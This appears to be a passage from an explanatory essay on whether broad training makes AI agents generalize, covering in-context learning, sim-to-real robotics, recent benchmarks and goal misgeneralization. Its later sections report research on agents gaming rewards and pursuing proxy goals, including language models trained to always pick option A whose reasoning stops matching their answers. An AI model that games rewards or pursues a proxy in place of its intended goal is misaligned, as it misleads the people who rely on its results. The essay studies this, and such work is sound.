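The evidence is mixed on whether networks trained on a very large number of tasks keep the general method. Raventós and colleagues trained their small network for four times as long and found the same threshold, which suggests that the general method is permanent above that threshold. But in the other paper's simplest problem, guessing the mix of colored balls in an urn, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly toward memorizing.

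*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports evidence of two thresholds in the number of training tasks. The transformers learned to continue sequences in which each step depends only on the one before, and each task was a different set of odds for the next step. Below the lower threshold, the network never learns the best general method, because the circuit for memorizing forms first. Between the two thresholds, it generalizes for a while and later memorizes. Above the upper threshold, it keeps generalizing indefinitely, apparently because it can no longer store and retrieve so many tasks reliably.

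Between the two thresholds, a network keeps the general method only temporarily, for a time roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold. If the upper threshold were 1,000 tasks, a network trained on 900 would keep the method about four times as long as one trained on 800. Anyone who stopped training too early could easily mistake the method for a permanent one.

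The amount of data matters as well as the number of tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, consider documents that each have one hidden topic, which is a set of word frequencies. The general method estimates these frequencies from the document itself. It adds one to the number of times a word has appeared so far, then divides by the sum of the document's length so far and the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that has appeared 7 times in the first 96 gets a probability of 8/128, or about 6 percent.

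A network can learn this rule from an amount of data that doesn't depend on how many topics there are. To memorize, it has to learn the frequency of every word in every topic, so it needs many more words of training text than

(number of topics) × (size of the vocabulary).

Multiplying the number of topics by the number of words gives about 16,000 for 512 topics and 32 words, and about 262,000 for 8,192 topics. If the training text has a million words, the product matches the length of the text at about 31,000 topics. A network should memorize with far fewer topics than that and generalize with far more. With ten million words of training text, the figure would be about 310,000 topics. Transformers trained on such documents switched from memorizing to generalizing on the scale that the theory predicted.

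On this account, no fixed number of tasks makes a survivor general. A large enough network with enough data and training will eventually memorize any finite set of tasks, because memorizing scores better. As with the finished table in the break-even example, memorizing is eventually the better strategy unless new tasks keep arriving or there are too many to store.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports overfitting with few training tasks but not with many. Training error falls steadily in both cases, so the overfitting is not visible from training error alone.

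### Tasks from outside the training region

In the regression experiment, the new tasks came from the same source as the old ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead kept part of the range of tasks out of training. Each task was again a hidden list of numbers, but this time the list had ten numbers and was scaled to be a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. Training used only points within a certain angle of a chosen pole. An angle of 90 degrees covers half the sphere, and 180 degrees covers all of it.

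When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformer did well only on tasks from the training region, though it didn't fail completely outside it. From about 120 degrees on, it did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where there were no training tasks. Noise in the examples raised the necessary angle to about 135 degrees.

This is good evidence that training on a broad range of tasks can produce a model that works outside that range, but the untrained region was smaller than it sounds. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94 percent of it, and a cap of 135 degrees covers over 99 percent. The result is more impressive in three dimensions, where the threshold was again around 120 degrees but the cap covers only 75 percent of the surface.

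As in the earlier experiment, the network did well because it didn't fully adapt to its training. The ideal predictor for the training region would treat tasks outside it as impossible, so it would never guess one, whatever the examples showed.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks with different combinations of angle and number of tasks (4 to 2,048). Some networks memorized their tasks, some could handle new tasks only from the training region, and the rest could handle tasks from anywhere on the sphere. With a narrow angle, a network could have more than enough tasks to stop memorizing and still fail outside the training region. So a survivor can pass the threshold for handling new tasks from the training range without passing the threshold for handling a new range.

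The thresholds also depend on different things. The threshold of about 120 degrees was the same for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers and for lists of different lengths, whereas the number of tasks needed in the work of Raventós and colleagues rose with both the number of layers and the length of the list. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of a related effect, in which variety lets a network handle regions that could not come up in training. This kind of variety also speeds up learning, because the network first learns what the tasks share and can then learn their differences quickly.

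All the tasks on the sphere still have the same form, a weighted sum of the inputs. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers on functions whose form did not appear in training, and the transformers often failed. They behaved as if they were picking a function of a form that did appear in training and adjusting it to fit the examples.

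Suppose a network has learned to fit straight lines, and the new task is to square the input. The best line through the inputs 1, 2 and 3, with outputs 1, 4 and 9, is 4*x* − 3.33. For an input of 10, the network predicts about 37, but the answer is 100. Training on a million more straight lines wouldn't have helped. The formula firms made a similar mistake when they kept using the old demand curve after demand grew.

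### Breadth and later learning

The networks in these tests had stopped learning before they met the new tasks. Animals and firms usually keep learning, so we also want to know whether a varied history helps them improve after conditions change. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated world called Banyan to study this.

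In Banyan, an agent moves around a small grid, picking up objects and combining or transforming them to make a goal object. It can see the grid and knows which object to make, but it has to learn the recipe. The researchers can separately vary the wall layout, the objects a recipe uses, and the structure of the recipe, meaning which steps depend on which others. The rules for what two objects make when combined never change, so a new recipe is mostly a new combination of familiar parts.

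Seth and colleagues trained agents on one set of tasks, then continued training them on another. When the first set had little variety, success dropped sharply at the switch. As variety grew, the drop shrank toward zero, whichever of the three features the researchers varied. But only variety in recipe structure clearly helped the agents on the old tasks after they had trained on the new ones. The researchers think this is because an agent can apply the same order of steps to a different layout or set of objects, whereas each new structure requires a new order.

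The benefit was smaller in a world with continuous movement, where the agent pushes a point around instead of stepping from square to square. The drop in success at the move shrank from about 95 percentage points with one recipe to about 50 with a thousand, so a thousand recipes were clearly not enough.

The researchers then moved agents through ten sets of tasks in a row. Each set combined *n* layouts with *n* recipe structures, so *n* = 16 gave up to 256 combinations and *n* = 256 gave up to 65,536.

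| | *n* = 16 | *n* = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first set, after training on it | 69 percent | 77 percent |
| Success on the tenth set, after training on it | 94 percent | 81 percent |

The agents with moderate variety kept getting better at learning new sets. Those with the most variety started each new set about as well as they had finished the last one, but then improved very little. Between these two values of *n*, more variety always meant a lower final score on the tenth set.

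The success of the agents with *n* = 256 on the first set rose from 77 to 93 percent over the whole sequence, though they had no further practice on it. This suggests that the problem was not simply too little time for so many combinations. If they had only been gaining general skill, however, they should have done as well on the tenth set as on the first. Seth and colleagues suggest that what an agent learns early shapes how it learns later, so further training keeps refining what the sets have in common at the expense of what is particular to the new one.

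The problem persisted with a larger network, a transformer, and each of three standard methods for helping networks keep learning. It also appeared in Kinetix, a simulated physics world with no recipes. Each remedy was tested alone, so a combination might still work, and most were tested with only a few runs. None of the test worlds is much like the real world.

If the result holds more widely, the best amount of variety depends on how long a survivor will stay in the new place. The delivery company might want the most varied training possible if its robot must work well on its first morning in a new town. If the robot will spend years there and can keep learning, training in fewer kinds of town might make it better at the job in the end.

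## How do broadly trained agents fare in conditions absent from training?

In the tests on game levels and regression problems, researchers built both the training tasks and the new ones, so they knew exactly how the two differed. A robot trained in simulation encounters differences in the real world that nobody listed beforehand, and people give language models problems that the developers didn't anticipate. Broadly trained agents now often do well in such conditions, though much more reliably on some kinds of new task than on others.

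### The real world as one more variation

Robots learn slowly and wear out, so engineers prefer to train them in simulation. But no simulator is exact, and a program may learn to rely on something true only in simulation. Domain randomization guards against this by varying the simulator so widely that the real world should fall within the range. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a network to locate objects on a table from camera images. They covered the simulated scenes in random, deliberately unrealistic textures and varied the lights, the camera position and the irrelevant objects.

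Without training on any real images, the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters, even when something partly hid them. This was accurate enough for a robot to pick objects out of real clutter. Both the amount and the kind of variety in the training images mattered. With 10,000 training images, accuracy dropped sharply if the images used fewer than 1,000 different textures. A network trained without irrelevant objects in its images made much larger errors when the real table had some on it.

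Varying the textures teaches a network to ignore them. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains this by treating each image as the product of relevant properties, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture, which vary independently. If the right answer doesn't depend on texture, minimizing the average error over random textures pushes the network toward predictions that don't depend on it. With this method, the designers decide in advance which cues are unreliable, whereas invariant risk minimization is meant to discover them. If the delivery company trained its robot on pavements of random colors, the robot would no longer mistake pale limestone for snow. But it would also ignore color in a town where pale ground did mean snow.

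A robot can't ignore a property like grip, because the right speed depends on it. Suppose the robot trains on flat streets where the grip is 0.8 or 0.2, can't tell which from its camera, and must always be able to stop within half a meter. Without memory, it can safely drive no faster than 1.4 meters per second anywhere, which is half its safe speed on dry pavement. Adding black ice with a grip of 0.1 to its training would cut this to 0.99. A robot that taps its brakes and remembers the result can still drive at 2.8 on dry streets, so the extra variety barely slows it.

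*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that training in randomized simulations can be enough for success in the real world under fairly mild conditions, and shows that memory is important. According to the paper, engineers usually build a simulator close to the real environment and calibrate it against the physical system before randomizing it. This helps ensure that the randomized range includes the real world, so much of the success comes from measuring the "new" environment beforehand.

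### A hand and a cube

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) took the method much further at OpenAI in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. They trained a network entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube with one five-fingered robot hand. An ordinary algorithm calculated which faces to turn, so the network only had to move the fingers.

Their main innovation was to widen the ranges automatically. Each randomized property has a lower and an upper limit, which start out equal, so at first there is just one environment. Every so often, the program sets one property to one of its limits, such as the largest cube size allowed, and records how well the hand performs. It moves that limit outward if the average result is good enough and back in if the result is poor. The environments therefore get harder as the hand improves.

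The designers no longer had to guess how wide each range should be, but they still had to decide what to vary. They kept the task the same and varied conditions such as the cube's size, friction, gravity, the lighting and the camera positions. They also let randomly generated networks disturb the simulation, to stand in for physical effects they couldn't model.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* reports ten trials of its best controller on the real robot, each starting from a difficult scramble that takes 43 successful moves to undo, counting face turns and flips of the whole cube. The controller got at least halfway in six trials and finished in two. A version trained on ranges of simulated conditions that people had set manually never got halfway. Broader training helped a lot, but a perfect controller would presumably finish nearly every time, so someone who assumed that the hand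 maximizes its chance of success would still predict its results badly.

The researchers also tried disturbances that were not part of training. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied two of its fingers together, threw a blanket over it, and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand could usually keep turning and flipping the cube, though not as well as before. They gave no success rates for these demonstrations, so we can't say how much each disturbance reduced performance.

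The best evidence of a general capacity comes from further tests in simulation. The network had a memory, but its weights were fixed after training. When the researchers erased the memory partway through a trial, the hand flipped the cube more slowly, then sped up again. Much the same happened when they suddenly changed the simulated physics. When they locked a joint, performance dropped and then partly recovered. A fixed response would not be expected to improve during a trial, so the network was probably using information from its first few moves to adapt to the particular cube and hand.

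Later robots have trained on much more than simulations. In *π0.5*, the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) tested mobile robots on chores, such as putting dishes in a sink, in homes absent from their training. Performance improved as the number of training locations grew, and a version trained in 104 locations did about as well as one that had also trained in the test homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other kinds of robot and material from the web, so the number of homes understates the variety the robot needed.

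### Millions of games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, DeepMind's simulated three-dimensional environment. A computer generates both the landscape and the rules of each game, such as holding a certain object while staying out of an opponent's sight. The last generation of agents trained on about 3.4 million tasks, made from roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They could do a wide range of tasks held out of training, and failed completely only on a small percentage, which people couldn't do either. The tests also included games that researchers designed by hand, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

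The XLand agents could see their goal. DeepMind's next agent, AdA, also had to discover hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. It got several trials at each task and could remember the earlier ones. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compared it with human players on 30 hand-made tasks that it hadn't trained on. Both improved with more trials, and on most of the tasks AdA improved at least as fast as the people did. AdA's score rose with practice on over 80 percent of the tasks but not on the rest, so even a pool of billions of training tasks hadn't prepared it to adapt to every new one.

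These results depended on the difficulty of the tasks as well as their variety. Both projects chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time, much as the robot hand's ranges widened only when it was ready. If tasks are drawn at random from a huge pool, a beginner gets mostly tasks it can't complete and learns nothing from them. The order of the tasks may therefore matter as much as their number, even when an agent trains on billions of them.

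Both agents were limited by current standards. They were tested only in the simulator they were trained in, with the same kinds of object and the same physics. The tests were new mainly in how they combined familiar elements, though AdA shows that an agent can learn to investigate which combination it faces.

### Language models and other kinds of task

A language model first learns to predict text from a large part of the written record. Developers then train it with rewards on tasks such as fixing code, solving mathematics problems or using a web browser. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) survey these training environments in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. They find good methods for checking that an environment works correctly, but much less research on measuring its diversity, complexity and realism. They also say the field has yet to establish "environment scaling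 laws". Nobody can therefore draw a curve for language models like the one Cobbe and colleagues drew for CoinRun, although separate experiments provide some of the evidence.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared further training by reward with further training on worked examples, which the model learned to imitate. They then changed the rules of the tasks for the test. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from the values of four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions like "north" in training but had to use directions like "left" in the test.

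| Accuracy under the new rules | Before further training | After training by reward | After imitating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 percent | 15.0 percent | 3.4 percent |
| Navigation | 80.8 percent | 91.8 percent | 1.3 percent |

Both methods used only one set of rules, so breadth can't explain the difference between them. Training by imitation made the model much worse at following new rules, presumably because it copied answers that fit the old ones. Training by reward let the model find its own way to the answer. But the gain from reward on the card game was small, and 15 percent is still a poor score. The models were small by today's standards, so the direction of the difference is more informative than the exact numbers.

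Carryover between subjects may also depend on the text a model first learned from. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models by reward on 92,000 examples from six domains. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily with training in other domains, while logic puzzles, simulation and tables needed training in the same domain. The researchers point out that mathematics, code and science are more common in the text models first learn from. If that explains the pattern, training by reward in one domain mostly helps a model use abilities it already has in another.

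Two further results make this more plausible. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained a small model only on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and its mathematics scores improved by 8.6 percent. Poker might have taught the model to weigh cases carefully, or it might have brought out an ability the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a related model at random for its answers to mathematics problems, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model could already do. They often failed to improve models from other families.

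This complicates the reply from breadth. If a model trained on poker gets better at algebra, we can't conclude that poker selected for a general capacity. The capacity may have come from the model's earlier training on text, so we should look there for the breadth that matters.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small interactive games that come with no instructions, so a player must work out both how each game works and what counts as winning. According to the trade publication R&D World, every leading AI system that the organizers tested at launch scored below 1 percent, while human testers showed that all the games were solvable. A skeptic could reasonably have taken this as a sign that broad training had produced no general ability to learn new rules.

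That changed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and used no more actions than people did. The organizers found that once a leading model grasps how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that it used 64.1 percent fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games.

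The earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent without an OpenAI adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls, and 99.9 percent with it. The model's training was the same in both cases. Without the adapter, it repeatedly lost its earlier reasoning, much like the robot hand after the researchers erased its memory. A low score in a new environment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training was too narrow. The selected agent may have a general ability but no way to retain what it learns.

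### New calculations in physics

The games are new but artificial. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but specialists in neighboring fields would need much longer. Each problem has an answer that a computer can check and nobody could guess.

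Many of the problems are variations on published work. In one, the agent had to adapt a paper's calculation of how information leaves a certain kind of black hole from five dimensions to four. It had to find the right method, adjust the equations, and solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they are ill-behaved. One of the paper's coauthors took about a day to do this.

| Agent | Solved with web search, out of 50 | Solved without |
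|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that those answers were right and the experts' solutions contained errors. They ran each agent only once under each condition, so small differences between the columns mean little.

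Some of the weaker agents failed just as the list firms did. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM found the published paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Even Opus once used the starting values from a published paper instead of those in the question, a mistake it didn't make without web access. Familiar material can therefore hurt an agent in a new situation that resembles an old one, because the agent can easily reuse the old answer.

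Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, where a known technique extends a known result. On the scale of novelty used for the delivery robot, most are new combinations or modest changes of structure, and the known technique still works. No agent solved the one problem that worked backward, which gave a curve and asked, somewhat imprecisely, for an equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues also note that agents have gone beyond turn-the-crank research by solving important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, though theoretical physics has not yet had a notable breakthrough led by an agent.

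The researchers suggest that calculating is only the last stage of physics. A physicist also has to build theories, ask the right questions, and switch to a simpler question when the first proves too hard. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching direction and, when asked for new problems, dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They acknowledge that they couldn't quantify these impressions.

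### Judging what is worth doing

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure this sort of judgment in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt confident. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

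The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at other work.

Even 60 percent is weak evidence of skill. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would get 60 percent or more right about 4 percent of the time, and if a dozen models guessed independently, the best would reach that score more than a third of the time. The leading models in Baig and colleagues' paper scored from about 41 to 60 percent, which is roughly the spread that guessing would produce. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69 percent, which is hard to attribute to luck. One reader of *TASTE* objected that people and models both put in too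 little effort, since the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and Fable did very little reasoning. A test that allowed more time and more reasoning might give a different result.

Models struggle to predict which proposals experts will like, but the difficulty doesn't seem to come from safety research as a subject. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can measure. The best methods clearly reduced the failures they targeted. They also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had developed them for. So agents can do useful safety research when they can measure their success numerically.

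In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks where success is easy to check and how it performs on open-ended ones. In their group's first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) similarly found that none of six models did the research group Epoch AI's own work tasks to the standard it expects of its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities.

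One simple explanation is that training by reward selects only for what can be scored, and a correct proof or a working program is much easier to score than a good choice of research question. A developer could add a million more checkable tasks, from every branch of science, without ever rewarding a good choice of question. Nelson and Winter's point about firms applies here, because training has not tested this part of the model's behavior. If this is right, a wider variety of checkable tasks may not help much, and developers would need training environments that score judgment itself.

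How far models fall short may also depend on how specific the judgment has to be. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature as of 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the research communities' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Both *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* measure agreement with people, which isn't quite the same as being right. A model with unusually good ideas could disagree with most researchers and get a low score. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but it matters because experts can be wrong. The physics test had a checkable answer, and the researchers found that some of the experts had got it wrong.

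### What is new to a model that has read almost everything?

Cobbe and colleagues generated all the CoinRun levels themselves, so they could be certain that a program had never trained on a test level. Hardly anyone can be as certain that a language model has never trained on a test problem, because its training text is too large to read, developers seldom publish it, and it may contain the problem's answer in different words or notation.

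Taking away web search lowered Astra's score on the physics test by only three problems, although many of the test's problems depend on formulas from specialized papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. A problem that would be unfamiliar to nearly every physicist may therefore resemble material the model saw in training.

The researchers didn't publish the answers, but some of the experts had used AI tools while preparing their problems, so the researchers can't rule out that solutions leaked. Still, a partial leak is much less likely to explain a nearly perfect score than a middling one. If ten of the 50 problems leaked and Astra solved all ten for that reason, it still solved 39 of the other 40. For DeepSeek, which solved 27 with web search, the same leak would leave 17 out of 40, or about 43 percent instead of 54.

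Direct tests for memorization can also give wrong results. A reader commenting on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* pointed out that its test had classed a December 2025 paper as memorized by Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released in October 2025. Perhaps the model could predict the paper's contents from earlier work, which is closer to the ability the researchers wanted to measure than to memorization.

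Dates can show that a model hasn't seen a particular answer, as in *IdeaTaste*, but not that it hasn't seen the method. The rules of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games were new when the games came out, but later models could have trained on the games or on people's descriptions of how to play them. We therefore can't tell from a rising score whether the rules were still new to the later models.

A more direct check is to change a known problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Chu and colleagues did this with the face cards, and the black hole problem does it by removing a dimension. A model that relies on memory will give the old answer, as Gemini and GLM did. If a model passes, we know that it adjusted to that change, but not how it would handle one that nobody anticipated.

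## When skill carries over to a new situation, does the goal carry over too?

The as-if prediction holds in a new situation only if the survivor can still reach goals there and still pursues the goal that selection scored. The experiments with the robot hand and physics problems mostly tested ability, because the researchers set the goal and checked whether the agent could reach it.

An agent that survives selection can keep its skill in a new situation but use it to pursue a proxy goal, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralization. The agent still behaves as if it were optimizing something, but that is a different quantity from the one selection scored.

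### The coin at the end of the level

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations. One used the video game CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the far right end of the level. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

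The agent still got past monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes hitting the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50 percent. The difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent's score hardly changed.

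So 100,000 levels were enough to teach the skill but not to determine which goal the agent learned. The terrain and obstacles varied, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so training couldn't separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end. Similarly, the delivery robot could have trained in 400 towns on the plain without ever encountering a hill.

The agent's reward estimates fit the goal of getting to the wall at the end of the level, but its moves fit the goal of going right, so even "reach the end" doesn't quite describe what it was doing. One part of the agent estimated how much reward was coming, and another chose its moves. The estimates were highest near the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Koch and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. An observer who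 switched from predicting "coin" to predicting "wall" after the first test would have been wrong again about the agent's moves.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the levels. With 2 percent, the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level about a third as often as when the coin was never moved, and moving it in more levels reduced this failure further. Training was surprisingly sensitive to a very small difference in average score. If an agent that always runs right gets a moved coin 59 percent of the time, as in the replication, then moving the coin in 2 percent of levels lowers its average success by only 0.02 × 41, or about 0.8 percentage points.

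### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues describe a case that nobody set up on purpose. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. It got a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner.

The researchers then gave the agent a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the partner and was penalized repeatedly, even though it could observe its past rewards and so had the information it needed to stop. It would have done much better by moving at random or not moving at all. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability and did less damage.

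More ability can therefore make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a hypothetical agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is worth having. If the second model is wrong, improving the first makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal. This is a problem for the argument that broad training helps, because varied training often improves the agent's model of how the world works. Good results in new environments don't rule out the problem if the proxy and the intended goal still agree there.

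### The same effect in language models

The agents in these older experiments were small networks trained only in their own simulated world. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so one might hope it would infer the intended goal.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested this with a version of the coin experiment. They turned school math problems into questions with four options, always made option A correct, and trained models by rewarding correct answers. A model could therefore earn every reward by choosing A without doing any math. They then tested the models on new questions with the correct answer in a random position. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 to 31 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and it chose A on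 94 percent of questions, up from 26 percent.

Some of the models could still do the math. In about 66 percent of cases, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights wrote reasoning that supported the right answer but picked a wrong option, according to another AI model that checked the reasoning. After training with shuffled answers, it did this in 6 percent of cases. Larger Qwen models mostly avoided the problem, with rates of 10 percent at 7 billion weights and 5 percent at 14 billion. But size can't be the only factor, because the Llama model had the problem despite being larger than the 7-billion-weight Qwen model.

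The habit of choosing A also spread beyond math. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights chose A 77 percent of the time after training with A always correct, compared with 27 percent after training with shuffled answers. Mishra and colleagues then trained the models further with shuffled answers, which brought some of them close to normal on math. But in two of its three runs, the 1.5-billion-weight model still chose A on about 84 percent of the non-math questions. Adding variety late may therefore remove a proxy goal in the subject it covers but not in others.

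Language models can also pursue things that their current task doesn't reward. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a small grid world always succeeded when it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. But it was also drawn toward keys that opened nothing. Koch and colleagues had seen something similar in an agent rewarded for opening chests in a maze. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were twice as common as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it could use only half of them.

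### How variety separates a proxy from the goal

In the coin experiment, there are four possible combinations of goal and proxy.

| | Agent reaches the end | Agent stops short of the end |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets the coin | Reward; common in training | Reward; never happens in training |
| Agent misses the coin | No reward; never happens in training | No reward; common in training |

When the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent reaches both or neither, so one that seeks the coin gets the same score as one that seeks the end. More practice on such levels can't distinguish them, just as a thousand years at familiar costs couldn't distinguish the formula firms from the list firms. If the coin is halfway along, an agent can reach one without the other, and the two agents get different scores.

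The argument for broad selection is that more varied environments give more chances for a proxy goal to produce different behavior from the real goal. Selection can work against the proxy wherever that happens, even if the designers don't know the proxy exists.

A few training cases in which a simpler strategy fails can change an agent's behavior well beyond those cases. When Shah and colleagues placed coins at random within the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to get coins anywhere in a level. It hadn't seen coins further to the left during training, but going for the coin was apparently easy to learn once "always run right" had stopped working.

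The separating cases have to separate the right features, though. Koch and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star. The gems in training had always been yellow, so nothing in training made this the wrong choice.

Suppose that all the gems in training share ten features, including shape and color, and that the agent seeks objects with some combination of these. All 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, possible combinations fit the training. A million more gems with the same ten features would rule out none of them, but one rewarded gem that shared only its shape with the others would rule out every combination except shape alone. As in the theorems on invariance, the result depends on whether the environments differ in the features that could mislead the agent.

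### How rare can the separating cases be?

If training rarely includes cases where the goal and a proxy for it favor different actions, an agent can ignore those cases and still score well. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a simple version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the proxy and the goal favor different actions in a share α of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average score is within α of the best possible. Training that stops at any agent scoring within α of the best possible may therefore produce this one.

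Whether the goal carries over depends on the share of levels that separate it from the proxy, not on the number of such levels. If the share is 1 percent, 10,000 levels include about 100 that separate the two and a million include about 10,000, but in both cases following the proxy lowers the agent's average reward by at most 0.01.

The theorem shows only that this failure is possible. Whether selection favors the proxy should also depend on how much harder the real goal is to pursue. Suppose that an agent looking for the coin makes more mistakes, which lower its score by 0.02 on every level, while an agent running to the end loses 0.5 on each separating level. Selection then favors the coin-seeker only if more than 4 percent of the levels (0.02 ÷ 0.5) are separating ones. If the agent running to the end loses only 0.25 on each of those levels, the threshold rises to 8 percent.

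The necessary share varied from task to task in experiments, so the 2 percent in the coin experiment is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used domain randomization to train agents as mice in simulated mazes. When the cheese was usually in one corner, the agents kept going to that corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 percent of training levels. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10 percent. When the proxy was a dish that usually had the cheese on it, about 1 percent was enough.

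The researchers also tried choosing training levels by the agent's regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the program trains it on more of those levels. They proved that, in the limit of perfect training, an agent that minimizes its worst regret can't lose much by pursuing a proxy in any level the program could have chosen. Their most advanced version worked in all three tasks at every share above zero that they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

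This is encouraging, because a designer can use the method without knowing what the proxy is. But to measure regret, that version calculated the exact best possible score for each level, which is rarely possible outside a simple maze. When it had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary domain randomization on keys and chests. The method also needs a reliable reward in separating levels and a way to find or make those levels, such as mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

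### Things that never come apart

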